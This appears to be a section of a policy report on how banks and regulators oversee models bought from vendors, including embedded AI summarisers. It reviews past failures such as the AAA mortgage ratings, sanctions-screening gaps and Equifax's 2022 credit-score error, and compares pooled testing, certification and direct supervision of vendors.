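No regulator appears to have publicly penalised a bank for leaving a vendor's model out of its inventory. This is weak evidence that such omissions are rare, since a bank that doesn't know about a model can't trace a bad decision to it.

Supervisors have criticised banks' model inventories without naming the banks. In 2013 the Federal Reserve reported that, among the largest US banking groups, those with weaker capital planning could not identify all the models they used for it. This happened even though the groups had large risk departments and the Federal Reserve graded the annual exercise that used the models, so their lists of scoring features in customer-service software were probably no better.

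The latest published criticism from the UK concerns monitoring more than inventories. *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (Bailey, 2025) summarised for the Prudential Regulation Authority what auditors had reported about the models that major UK banks use to estimate loan losses. The reports indicated that banks would need several years to fully meet the regulator's model risk principles, which had already been in force for 16 months. Some banks had not defined how they would monitor new models, and some had trouble with the accuracy of their monitoring code. Auditors look at loan-loss models every year, so a bank that still struggles to monitor those is unlikely to be monitoring a vendor's complaints tool any better.

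### Software that looked like a calculator

There is no clear public case of a bank that wrongly classified a vendor's model as ordinary software and was harmed as a result. The closest case is an error at Wells Fargo, in software that seems to have been the bank's own. In 2018 the bank disclosed that the program it used to decide which struggling borrowers could get easier mortgage terms had overstated legal fees. The bank had wrongly refused or failed to offer new terms to about 870 customers, and 545 of them lost their homes.

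It is not publicly known whether Wells Fargo treated the program as a model. But a bank that excludes simple arithmetic from its model checks, as the 2026 guidance allows, could miss a wrong figure in an eligibility calculation.

### The rating agencies before 2008

The most costly case of trusting someone else's model came before the 2011 guidance. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and divided each bundle into slices. Investors in the top slice were paid first and lost nothing until losses had wiped out the lower slices. Rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) used models to estimate the risk, and gave many of the top slices their highest grade, AAA. The seller paid for the rating. A bank that bought the security therefore received the output of a model it had neither chosen nor tested, attached to a product it wanted for another reason.

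A model's estimate of risk depended heavily on how it treated defaults that happen together. Suppose a bundle contains 100 mortgages, and the top slice loses money only if more than 15 borrowers default. If each borrower has a 5% chance of defaulting, independently of the rest, the top slice loses money about once in 27,000 times. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that house prices fall everywhere. Each borrower has a 23% chance of defaulting if prices fall and a 3% chance if they don't. The average is still 5% (0.1 × 23% + 0.9 × 3%), but the top slice now loses money almost one time in ten.

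The agencies allowed for some tendency of borrowers to default together, but far too little. A bank could have done the calculation above without seeing the agencies' code.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top grade, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those it rated AAA in 2006. Moody's had no model specifically for subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, until late 2006, when it had already rated nearly 19,000 subprime securities.

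UBS, the Swiss bank, wrote off $18.7 billion on US mortgage investments in 2007. It told shareholders in April 2008 that its risk staff had relied on AAA ratings and had not analysed the underlying loans. Regulators had encouraged this reliance. A US bank had to hold $4 of capital against $100 of ordinary mortgages but only $1.60 against $100 of AAA securities made from them, so questioning the rating could reduce a bank's profits.

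In March 2008, supervisors from five countries compared how large financial firms had fared in the first months of the crisis. The firms that avoided the worst losses had been sceptical of credit ratings and had built up their own staff to assess the underlying loans. This is probably the best evidence that independent checks on judgements bought from outside are worth paying for, although those firms may also have been more careful in other ways.

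Buyers also had no way to spot a simple coding error. Early in 2007, a Moody's analyst found that one had raised the model's results for one type of complex debt security by 1.5 to 3.5 grades. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported in 2010 that a Moody's committee then left the ratings unchanged, partly out of concern for the company's reputation. Investors learned of the error from the press in May 2008.

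S&P paid $1.375 billion in 2015 and Moody's paid nearly $864 million in 2017 to settle with US federal and state authorities over the rating agencies' wider conduct.

### Software that screens customers and payments

Since 2011, the clearest public cases involving purchased software have concerned financial crime. Banks must check their customers against lists of people under sanctions, and most buy software to do it. This software probably counts as a model if it scores how similar two names are, but not if it looks only for exact matches.

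OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, found that the vendor system JPMorgan Chase used to screen customers from about 2007 to October 2013 failed to match six of them with the US sanctions list. The bank processed 85 transactions for those customers, worth $46,127.04. OFAC issued a formal finding of violation but no fine. The software could not match names that contained hyphens, initials or an extra middle or last name, according to Davis Polk's *OFAC Enforcement Action Highlights Risk of Indirect Sanctions Violations*.

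A buyer can find this fault in an afternoon by taking 200 names from the sanctions list, adding a hyphen to some and a middle name to others, submitting them all and counting the misses. JPMorgan had noticed weaknesses in the software by 2010, and spent about two years improving it before moving to another system in 2013. The failure was partly one of speed, since knowing about a fault doesn't help much if the bank keeps using the product for three years.

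Oklahoma's MidFirst Bank misunderstood how often its vendor checked customers against the sanctions list. OFAC (2022) found that the bank had processed 34 payments for two people in the 14 days after they were added to the list. The vendor screened new customers, and existing customers whose names or addresses had changed, every day. It screened the whole customer base only once a month, but MidFirst believed this happened daily, according to the OFAC finding quoted by Compliance Week. The software worked as the contract specified, so an accuracy test would have missed the problem unless it also measured how long the software took to flag a newly listed name.

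The most troubling case is U.S. Bank, because its own testing revealed the problem and it then stopped testing. The bank monitored payments with a commercial product called SearchSpace, and capped the number of alerts based on how many staff it had to investigate them. It also checked some of the payments that fell just under the cut-off for an alert, which is known as below-the-line testing. In November 2011, staff calculated that about a quarter of the payments checked this way over the past year had been suspicious enough to report to the authorities. The bank did not raise the cap, and in 2012 it ended the testing.

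In February 2018 its parent company agreed to pay $613 million to settle with federal prosecutors and regulators. The settlement also covered its failure to report a customer who ran an illegal payday-lending business. The bank had chosen the cap, so SearchSpace was not at fault for it. A vendor's test report would never have revealed the cap, because the weakness lay in how one buyer had set up the product.

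### Equifax, spring 2022

Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. On 17 March 2022, it changed code in its Online Model Server, which calculates many of these scores. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025) explains that Equifax had put "test code" into the live system, so some calculations used a fixed date instead of the current one.

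Many of the facts used in a credit score, such as the age of a person's oldest account and the number of times they applied for credit in the past month, depend on the date. If the fixed date was a year old, an account opened ten years ago would look nine years old, which would lower the score, while three credit applications from last week would be missing, which would raise it. Some scores were therefore too low and others too high, though most were wrong by only a little.

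About 12% of the scores changed, according to an industry source in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022). Fewer than 9% moved by 10 points or less, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. Fox Business' *Equifax sent lenders inaccurate credit scores on millions of consumers* reports that 18% of applicants at one big bank had wrong scores. At one car lender, a few applicants went from having no score to one in the 700s, on a scale of 300 to 850.

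Equifax opened an investigation on 22 March, five days after the change. It fixed part of the problem on 6 April and the rest on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024). No public account identifies who noticed the error or what prompted the investigation, and there is no sign that a lender found it first.

Lenders heard about the error in May. One of the earliest dated notices, SharperLending's *Equifax OMS Issue Remediated* (2022), is from 19 May, 58 days after Equifax began to investigate. SharperLending, a company further down the supply chain, told users of its lending software that the error had affected requests in every format, including those sent through its connection to Equifax's newer cloud service. A lender might reasonably have assumed that the newer connection avoided a fault in the old system.

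In August Maxine Waters, then chair of the House Financial Services Committee, asked the heads of seven large banks when they had learned of the wrong scores and how many customers they had turned down because of them. She gave them a week to reply (Waters, 2022). Their answers, which do not seem to be public, would show whether monitoring at the country's best-equipped banks had caught any of the errors.

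The usual monitoring probably would not have caught the change in scores. If a bank tracked the population stability index with bands 50 points wide, a 10-point change would move a score into another band about one time in five. With 12% of scores moving by that much, roughly 2.4% of applicants would change bands. Even if they all moved the same way between two bands that each held a fifth of the applicants, the index would be about 0.006, far below the conventional threshold of 0.1.

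A lender would have had a better chance of catching the error by checking the same people's scores repeatedly. Suppose it had checked the scores of 50 employees every day, with their permission. If the error affected 12% of people, the chance that it would miss all 50 is 0.88⁵⁰, or about 0.2%. Scores also change for ordinary reasons, so the lender would have to compare the number of changes on 17 March with the number on a normal day. Six unexplained changes overnight would justify calling Equifax.

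Mortgage lenders had some accidental protection because they usually obtain scores from all three bureaus, and many use the middle one. If the scores are 700, 712 and 720, and the last comes from Equifax, the lender uses 712. An error that lowers the Equifax score by 25 points, to 695, makes 700 the middle score, so the score the lender uses falls by only 12 points. A lender that used Equifax alone would have used a score 25 points too low.

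Estimates of the harm differ because sources count different things. Equifax (2022) said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores had shifted by 25 points or more, and that only a small number might have received a different credit decision. The CFPB later cited Equifax's own analysis that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 had lost 25 points or more. These figures can both be right, since the 2022 figure includes scores that rose. If so, as many as 160,000 people may have had scores at least 25 points too high, which made them look safer to lenders than they were.

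Authorities responded slowly. Pennsylvania settled with Equifax for $485,000 in March 2024. National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores* reports that New York followed in January 2025, over an error that the company estimated had lowered the scores of about 76,000 New York residents. The CFPB issued its order on 17 January 2025, almost three years after the faulty change. The CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* shows that the $15 million penalty also covered the company's poor handling of consumers' disputes, so how much of it was for the scores is unclear.

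A class action produced a larger sum, a $100 million settlement for about four million people. A federal court gave it preliminary approval on 17 August 2026, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). If everyone claimed, each person would get $25 before legal fees. Equifax denies wrongdoing, and the final hearing is on 22 January 2027, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax agrees to $100 million settlement over credit score errors* (2026).

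Pennsylvania also required Equifax to tighten its control of changes, but several of the duties apply only to a change that Equifax can reasonably expect "to adversely impact" credit scores. Whoever released the test code in March 2022 presumably did not expect that effect, so those duties might not have covered the release.

### One supplier, thousands of banks

Small US banks depend on a few companies for their core software, which keeps customers' accounts and processes payments. The OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) cites a survey in which the three largest providers served more than 70% of US depository institutions in 2022, and the largest alone served 42%. The country had about 9,500 banks and credit unions at the time, so the largest provider served roughly 4,000 of them. Not every fault would affect all of them,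 because a large provider may run several separate systems.

In informal talks before the OCC published the request, community banks complained of bundled services they didn't need, high costs for leaving, limits on using other companies' products, and non-disclosure agreements that stop banks from comparing prices and contract terms. Several described bills so long and confusing that staff needed many hours to catch repeated errors. Banks that have this much trouble checking a supplier's bills are poorly placed to check its models. If the non-disclosure agreements also cover product faults, a bank that finds one may not feel free to warn other banks.

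This evidence is limited because the OCC was collecting complaints, and some of the banks praised their providers. A survey the OCC cites put banks' overall satisfaction at 3.19 out of 5, which is mediocre but not disastrous. The OCC described no case of a provider's model failing. It asked banks what trouble they have verifying that new products work and dealing with their providers over AI, so it evidently considered both questions open in November 2025.

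Credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers, have even less support. Their federal regulator, the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), has guidance only on models of interest-rate risk and last updated it in 2016, according to America's Credit Unions' *Government Accountability Office Report on AI and Financial Services*. The NCUA has not told credit unions how to test a fraud tool or credit score bought from a vendor.

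The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2025 that the NCUA also has no authority to examine technology providers, although credit unions increasingly rely on them for AI. In 2015, GAO had asked Congress to consider granting that authority, but Congress had not done so by February 2025. GAO also recommended that the NCUA extend its guidance to more kinds of models, and the NCUA generally agreed.

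GAO described gaps in oversight but did not show that any credit union had lost money or mistreated anyone because of them. However, a regulator would have trouble discovering such harm if it neither asked its institutions about most models nor inspected the vendors.

### The London Whale, a model the bank could read

JPMorgan's trading loss of 2012 suggests that vendor secrecy did not cause these failures. The bank lost about $6.2 billion after a unit in its Chief Investment Office made such large bets on companies' debt that other traders called one of its staff the London Whale. JPMorgan had built the relevant risk model itself, and its own reviewers had full access to it.

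The model estimated how much the unit could lose on a bad day. On 30 January 2012 the bank approved a new version, and the estimate fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million. The new version ran on a chain of spreadsheets into which someone copied figures by hand. One spreadsheet measured how much a rate had changed by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates, when it should have divided by their average. For a rise from 10 to 12, it gave 2 / 22, or 9%, instead of 2 / 11, or 18%. The error halved every measured change, which made the market look calmer than it was.

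JPMorgan's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that the reviewers had done only limited testing against past results. They had also approved the model on the understanding that the unit would make improvements, but the unit did not complete them. The unit was under pressure because it had exceeded its risk limit, and the new model brought its measured risk back under that limit. In September 2013, US and UK regulators fined the bank about $920 million.

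A reviewer with access to the code could have found the mistake in minutes, but none did. The bank most needed someone to ask why the measured risk had halved when the bets hadn't. A buyer can ask the same kind of question about any vendor's product by looking at its outputs. U.S. Bank's staff did reach a useful answer, but the bank ended the tests. In both cases, managers benefited from the wrong number, a problem that better vendor documents would not fix.

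### How far to trust the record

US law generally forbids banks from publishing what examiners tell them, so the public sees little unless a regulator issues a formal order or a bank collapses. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve, unusually, released its examiners' letters. The bank had 31 unresolved findings, about three times the average for similar banks. A typical bank of that size therefore had about ten, which the public could not see. It is unknown how many of those concerned bought models.

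Large failures are also much more likely to become public than small ones. Suppose vendor models fail 1,000 times at banks, and 50 of these failures are large. If half of the large failures become public but only one in 500 of the small ones, the public record will contain 25 large failures and about two small ones. A reader would wrongly conclude that vendor models rarely fail and that most of their failures are large. The sanctions cases at JPMorgan and MidFirst involved small sums but are public because OFAC publishes its findings of violation. A bank's other mistakes are not usually published this way.

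The same secrecy hides the regime's successes. If a bank's validator rejected a bad fraud tool in 2016, the bank bought another one and no newspaper reported it. Since 2011 no US bank appears to have collapsed because of a model it bought, and no failure on the scale of the AAA ratings has happened again. This record is fair evidence for the 2011 guidance, but the guidance deserves only part of the credit, because Congress and the regulators also raised capital requirements after the crisis, and Congress told regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules.

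The Equifax case is harder to defend that way. The guidance had been in force for eleven years, the product was among the most heavily used models in American finance, and the buyers included JPMorgan and Wells Fargo. If banks' monitoring had detected the error, someone would have had good reason to say so when Congress asked. That no one did is weak evidence, but it suggests that routine monitoring can miss a three-week fault that changes one score in eight.

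### Which failures embedded AI would repeat

| What went wrong | Nearest public case | With embedded AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the model | None at a named bank | More likely, because a feature can arrive without a purchase |
| The bank decided the software was not a model | None with bought software | More likely where the rules leave out generative AI |
| The bank trusted the seller's evidence | AAA ratings before 2008 | Likely, with smaller losses |
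| The vendor changed the product after the buyer's tests | Equifax, 2022 | More likely, and harder to detect in text |
| One fault reached many buyers | Equifax, 2022 | Likely, because many vendors rent the same few language models |
| The bank had reason to suspect a fault and carried on | U.S. Bank; JPMorgan, 2012 | About as likely as before |

Some of these failures should not recur with embedded AI. Regulators do not lower Aldmoor's capital requirement because its complaints software contains a summariser, so the bank does not have that incentive to believe the vendor. The summariser also does not manage a trading position that could lose $6 billion. Modern language models are less likely than the old screening software to mishandle a hyphenated name, although they fail in other ways. A buyer cannot make JPMorgan's spreadsheet mistake in a model it never edits, though the vendor can.

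Embedded AI is more likely to cause many small harms that nobody adds up. Equifax could correct its error because each score had a right value. It reran the calculation, sent lenders the new scores and counted the people who had lost 25 points. No equivalent calculation exists when an AI summary of a complaint leaves out a bereavement. The vendor can run the complaint through the model again, but the summary may change by chance alone, and the old version of the model may no longer be available.

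The lenders also had records of the score they had used for each applicant, so they could at least look for the people they had wrongly refused. Aldmoor can trace affected customers only if it keeps every summary as the handler saw it, with the date and the original letter. If the suite writes a new summary each time someone opens the file, and Pellworth announces in May that something went wrong in March, Aldmoor won't know which customers to call back.

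## Would shared testing or direct supervision of vendors work better?

If something did go wrong with the summariser in March, other buyers probably missed it too. Suppose Pellworth has 400 customers, and the fault spoils one extra summary in every 200. If each customer checks 20 summaries a week against the original letters, each finds one more bad summary every ten weeks, which looks like chance. Together they find 40 more a week, which would reveal the fault if anyone had all the results.

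The customers also repeat each other's work. If each spends 100 hours testing the summariser, together they spend 40,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work for one person. Many still lack the cases or the bargaining power to test it well. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, described a similar problem to US insurance regulators in August 2026. He said that each insurer may see only its own dependence on a supplier, and that testing rights and notice of updates can be hard to obtain, according to minutes from the regulators' national association (NAIC, 2026).

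Buyers could pool their tests, or an outside body could take over part of the work by certifying, supervising or registering vendors.

### Pooled testing

In a pool, buyers of the same product agree on definitions and test cases, and one team does the work that is the same for everyone. Suppose a full validation takes 200 hours, with 150 spent reviewing the vendor's documents and the design and running standard tests, and 50 spent testing the buyer's own cases. Twenty banks working separately would need 4,000 hours. A pool would need 1,150, with 150 for the shared work and 50 for each bank's own cases.

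Pooling also helps banks that have too few frauds to test a vendor's claim. A bank with 20 confirmed frauds a year would need 21 years to detect that a tool catches 75% of frauds instead of the promised 80%. Twenty such banks together have 400 frauds a year and would need just over one year, but they would have to use the same version of the tool and count frauds in the same way.

US banks have had a service of this kind since May 2020, when the Risk Management Association (RMA), a bankers' group, launched its Model Validation Consortium. RMA (2020) explained that hiring validators and paying outside firms were both expensive, and that banks outside the larger cities had particular trouble attracting staff. The consortium serves mid-tier and community banks at reduced cost, according to ProSight's *MRM Best Practices*, and only members of the association can use it. One of its services, according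 to RMA, is to find institutions that use the same vendor model and validate it for all of them. This is close to what Pellworth's customers need, but there seem to be no public figures on how many vendor models the consortium has tested this way, or on what it found.

The need for shared testing or direct supervision of vendors has probably grown. RMA (2023) surveyed banks' practices in 2022 and found that their use of vendor models was still increasing and that they were still concerned about how much the vendors' documents revealed. Charles River Associates reports that some practitioners also worry about how the 2026 guidance treats banks that rely heavily on third-party models.

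*Outsourced model validation*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, describes a group of European banks that worked with Standard & Poor's on a shared service for the more repetitive parts of validation. It reports doubts about whether such a service is practical, especially for US banks.

One good reason to doubt shared testing is that if the shared team misses a fault, every bank in the pool misses it. If 20 banks test separately and each has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A shared team would have to be very good to match that. But a bank that finds a fault on its own usually doesn't tell the others, so on average only two of the 20 learn of it. A shared team with a 50% chance of finding the fault would inform ten on average. Banks would do better than either if they tested separately and shared their findings,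 because all 20 would then learn of the fault 88% of the time. A pool that can't afford joint testing could therefore start by exchanging results, if the members' contracts allow it.

### One validator for a whole market

The European Union began a more ambitious trial in 2026. When two firms trade derivatives directly with each other, each may have to give the other collateral, called initial margin, in case it defaults. Many firms calculate the amount with the same model, the Standard Initial Margin Model (SIMM), developed by the industry association ISDA. If national regulators each validated the model separately for every firm, they would repeat a lot of work and might reach different conclusions.

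The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, therefore began validating the model centrally on 1 March 2026 (EBA, 2026). The EBA examines the model's design, calibration and coverage of products and risks, according to its *Validation of pro forma-initial margin models*. It also monitors the model's performance and decides whether ISDA's changes to the model require a new validation.

National regulators still check how each firm implements and governs the model, and whether the firm's own portfolio carries risks that the model handles badly. The consultancy iason (2026) describes this division and adds that the national authority must decide on a firm's application within six months. The central validation therefore doesn't replace a firm's own approval from its national authority. A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on fees to validate pro forma models* (2026) covers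 the fees that the EBA will charge for the central validation.

The EBA also needs data from users to see how the model performs in practice. From August to 2 November 2026, it consulted on what firms should report (EBA, 2026). It is too early to know whether the arrangement finds faults that separate validation would have missed.

SIMM is also an easier case than most embedded AI. ISDA publishes the method, the model produces a number, and firms need permission to use it, so they have a strong reason to cooperate. Corvane publishes little, and no law requires Aldmoor to get permission for a summariser. But the division of labour doesn't depend on those advantages. A central team could examine the parts of Pellworth's suite that are the same for every customer, and each customer could check its own settings and cases.

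### Certificates for vendors

A certificate would save a vendor from answering the same questions from each bank. In July 2020 the FDIC asked for comments on a voluntary certification scheme for banks' suppliers. A partnership between regulators and industry would write standards, and independent organisations would assess models, or the companies that supply technology and other services, against them. A bank could use the certificate in place of some of its own checks. The FDIC took comments until September 2020 but does not appear to have launched the scheme.

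The closest thing to shared testing that a buyer can get today is probably a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023 for how organisations manage AI. An outside auditor checks whether the company has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and effects on people, manages its suppliers and corrects problems. The certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter audits in between.

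The certificate confirms that the company's management system met the standard at the time of the audit, but not that any product is accurate. Pellworth could follow its own procedures, find that the summariser misses 30% of bereavements, record this as an acceptable risk and keep its certificate. Pellworth's certificate also doesn't cover Corvane.

A certificate's scope can also be narrower than a buyer assumes. The vendor chooses which parts of its business to have certified, and it may omit controls on the standard's list if it justifies doing so. Aldmoor should therefore ask for the certificate's scope and the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the vendor applies. If the certificate covers only Pellworth's payroll software, it is of little use to the complaints desk.

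Within those limits, a certificate can be useful. Aldmoor has no practical way to check whether Pellworth keeps a record of model versions or reviews its suppliers, but an on-site auditor can. A company without such records is unlikely to give reliable notice of a model change, even if its contract requires it.

### What UK firms asked for

In late 2025 the Bank of England held three separate discussions with insurers, smaller and UK-focused banks, and the largest international banks about what was slowing their use of AI. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that negotiations with AI providers were slow because some providers were more familiar than others with financial firms' obligations. Several participants suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology companies together to agree minimum standards for third-party AI providers. Others thought the market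 would eventually produce standards, though firms would lose opportunities while they waited.

Most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, and several praised the existing UK principles on model risk as pragmatic. But several warned that traditional validation, which concentrates on how a model turns inputs into outputs, would have to change as generative AI and agents spread. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system can do. Some also expected changing providers to become harder as AI agents became part of their core processes.

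These requests are useful evidence of what firms want, but the summary does not identify the speakers or count how many agreed. The participants also came from regulated firms and described slow purchasing as the problem. A standard written to speed up contracts might cover security and paperwork thoroughly but barely address whether the product works.

There are some signs of that. A taskforce of UK authorities and firms had begun work on common terms before the summary appeared. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, describes the taskforce's "Shared Responsibility Model", an agreed way for AI providers and financial firms to divide the management of security risks. It is a sensible start, but managing security risks would not necessarily prevent a summariser from leaving out a death.

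The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record that this separate industry group held a workshop on dependence on a few suppliers. The workshop identified disruption from model updates as a risk and saw a need for minimum standards and independent assurance of third parties. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that, by June 2026, members considered the taskforce's work a useful foundation for more consistency.

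Aldmoor would benefit most from a short standard that turns its contract terms on model versions, notice and testing into normal practice. These terms are the same for every buyer, and an auditor could check whether the provider kept to them.

### Supervising vendors directly

Since 1962, the Bank Service Company Act has let US regulators examine certain services that banks outsource, such as bookkeeping or statistical work, as if the banks had done the work themselves. The agencies use this power mainly to examine large technology suppliers, and they share their reports with banks that already have contracts with those suppliers. A bank that is still choosing a supplier generally can't see the reports, even though it has the most leverage at that stage.

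The Act seems broad enough to let an examiner ask how well a supplier's fraud model works, but examinations have concentrated on the supplier's management, security and ability to keep services running. Supervision also doesn't guarantee correct results. The CFPB had supervised Equifax for more than nine years when Equifax released its faulty code.

The UK and the EU have created newer regimes for the suppliers their financial systems depend on most. In the UK, the Treasury designates these suppliers as "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them together. According to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*, the regulators can make rules for these companies, demand information and take enforcement action. The companies must manage risks to their important services and communicate promptly with their customers during major incidents. They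 must also submit a self-assessment every year, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026).

Oversight of the UK's first four critical third parties began on 13 July 2026. They are UK or European arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Treasury expects the number of designated firms to remain small.

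Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), regulators designated 19 companies as critical technology providers on 18 November 2025. The list includes Bloomberg, IBM, Tata Consultancy Services and several of the cloud companies that the UK later chose, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*. Each company has a lead overseer from one of three EU authorities, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. The overseer can request information, inspect premises and fine a company that refuses to cooperate. Its recommendations don't bind the company, but as a last resort national regulators can make banks stop using the service.

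Dora's third-party list may give regulators only limited control over cloud providers, even though it includes some EU subsidiaries, according to Clancy and Pielichata's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (2026). UK and EU regulators agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on oversight (Insurance Journal, *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU*, 2026), which should at least spare suppliers from giving the same explanation twice.

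For embedded AI, the bigger difficulty is the narrow scope of oversight. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that UK oversight covers only the resilience of services and that designation differs from authorisation. Such an overseer would have little reason to intervene if a summariser ran without interruption but omitted every mention of a bereavement. Pellworth is also far too small to be designated.

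Corvane might not be too small to be designated a critical third party. Breeden wrote that an AI provider could become one if its failure threatened financial stability. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that the House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. After the November round, none of the nine designated companies was mainly a developer of language models, although the cloud companies among them also rent such models to customers.

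Even so, supervisors can see how many firms depend on the same supplier, which no buyer can. EU regulators chose their 19 companies partly from the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). If those registers recorded the model behind each product, a regulator that learned of a faulty update could work out which firms to warn. Some firms would still be missing, because a firm can list only the suppliers it knows about.

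### Registering vendors

Registering vendors takes regulators less work than supervising them. A vendor tells the regulator what it supplies and whom to contact. The regulator can then ask the vendor a question once instead of asking each of the vendor's customers.

US insurance commissioners have been considering direct supervision of companies that supply insurers with data and models. In late 2025, a working group of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners circulated a draft framework under which these vendors would register with state regulators and give them information. No state appears to have put it into force. There is a precedent, since states have long licensed the organisations that pool insurers' claims data and use it to estimate future costs.

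The commissioners have also tested a set of questions about AI for insurers themselves. Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, joined a pilot that began in March 2026 and was due to run through September. Some used the questions in examinations they had already planned, while others sent them out separately. Commissioners met almost weekly to compare experiences, and the Florida participant said close collaboration among the states made the pilot effective.

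The published results are mostly about the questions and do not show how many AI systems the insurers had or how many faults the examiners found. After the first months, the states revised the definitions of "AI system", "AI model", "materiality" and "direct consumer impact". They also changed how the questions treat generalised linear models, standard statistical formulas that insurers have used for decades to set prices (NAIC, 2026). Like banks, the commissioners had difficulty deciding what to count. They planned two more rounds of public comment before considering a final version at their autumn meeting.

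The draft includes questions about how insurers validate AI from vendors and how they oversee outside firms, such as claims handlers, that use AI on their behalf. But its opening table, which counts AI systems by business area, has no column for the supplier. An insurer may also suggest sending its existing inventory instead of filling in the table. If that inventory omits a summariser built into its claims software, the examiner will receive an incomplete answer with no sign that anything is missing.

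A register of vendors could reveal some of what insurers miss, because the vendor knows what it sells. It would work less well for embedded AI if vendors could decide that they don't supply models, as Proofpoint did with banks. Pellworth might never register because it thinks of itself as a maker of complaints software. Regulators could reduce this problem by basing the duty to register on what the product does, such as whether it scores, ranks or summarises information about customers.

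Buyers might also mistake registration for approval. Regulators can state that the two are different, but vendors will probably mention only the registration in their sales brochures. The risk seems worth taking if the register is cheap to run and includes notices of major model changes, which even the smallest buyer could read.

### Which checks can buyers share?

A sound objection to all of these remedies is that a general result can't show whether a product works on one buyer's cases. Suppose 20 small banks pool their results to test a fraud tool, and each bank has had 20 frauds. At 19 of them the tool catches 80%, as the vendor promised, but at the other, which serves mainly farmers, it catches only 40%. Together the banks count 312 frauds caught out of 400, or 78%. That is only one standard error below the vendor's claim, so the tool passes, even though it misses 12 of the 20 frauds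 at the bank that serves farmers.

The farm lender can detect a tool that catches only 40% of frauds without help from other banks. Even with only 20 frauds to test it on, the tool would fail a test of the vendor's claim 98% of the time. A small bank can therefore find a large problem of its own, and it needs shared testing only to find small shortfalls that affect every bank.

Between those extremes, a bank can combine its own results with those of similar banks. It counts the pool's average catch rate as a number of extra frauds, using more if the members' rates are alike and fewer if they vary widely. Suppose the average is 80% and the bank counts it as 40 extra frauds, 32 of them caught. If the bank caught 14 of its own 20, it would estimate its rate as (32 + 14) / (40 + 20), or 77%. For the farm lender, which caught 8 of 20, the same method would give (32 + 8) / (40 + 20), or 67%, which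 is far too high. The farm lender should use a pool of other farm lenders or rely on its own count.

Results for the summariser are easier to share if the pool reports a separate error rate for each type of letter. Suppose the pool finds the same rates as Aldmoor's own test, which were 1% for fees and service, 10% for debt and 30% for bereavement. Aldmoor's mix of letters gives an overall rate of 2.3%, but a seller of funeral plans whose letters were 50% fees and service, 10% debt and 40% bereavement would have an overall rate of 13.5%. A certificate giving only the 2.3% figure would badly mislead the seller, but both companies could use the three separate rates. Members would not have to exchange customers' letters, because each could grade its own and share only the counts.

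| Check | Who could do it | What the buyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the vendor records its suppliers, model versions and data flows | A certifier or regulator | Confirm that the check covered the product it uses |
| How outputs respond to changed inputs | The pool | Add cases typical of its own customers |
| Error rate for each type of case | The pool | Apply its own mix, and test types that other members rarely see |
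| Whether the model has changed | The pool | Run a few cases, since a vendor may update customers on different days |
| Where to set the threshold | Nobody else | Test with its own outcomes and staff numbers |
| How the feature affects staff | Nobody else | Watch people use it |

Shared testing may work best if it starts with detecting model changes. Instead of Aldmoor grading its panel of 200 summaries every week, forty of Pellworth's customers could each grade five in ten minutes and send the results to one coordinator. If Corvane replaced the model for everyone at once, the combined panel would detect the change as well as Aldmoor's own. If Pellworth introduced the new model to a quarter of its customers first, the change would affect only about 50 of the 200 cases and could go unnoticed. The coordinator should therefore also compare groups of customers.

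Hospitals that tested Epic's revised sepsis model found that each site needs its own threshold, even when the product is identical. An outside tester also can't know that some of Aldmoor's handlers read only the summary.
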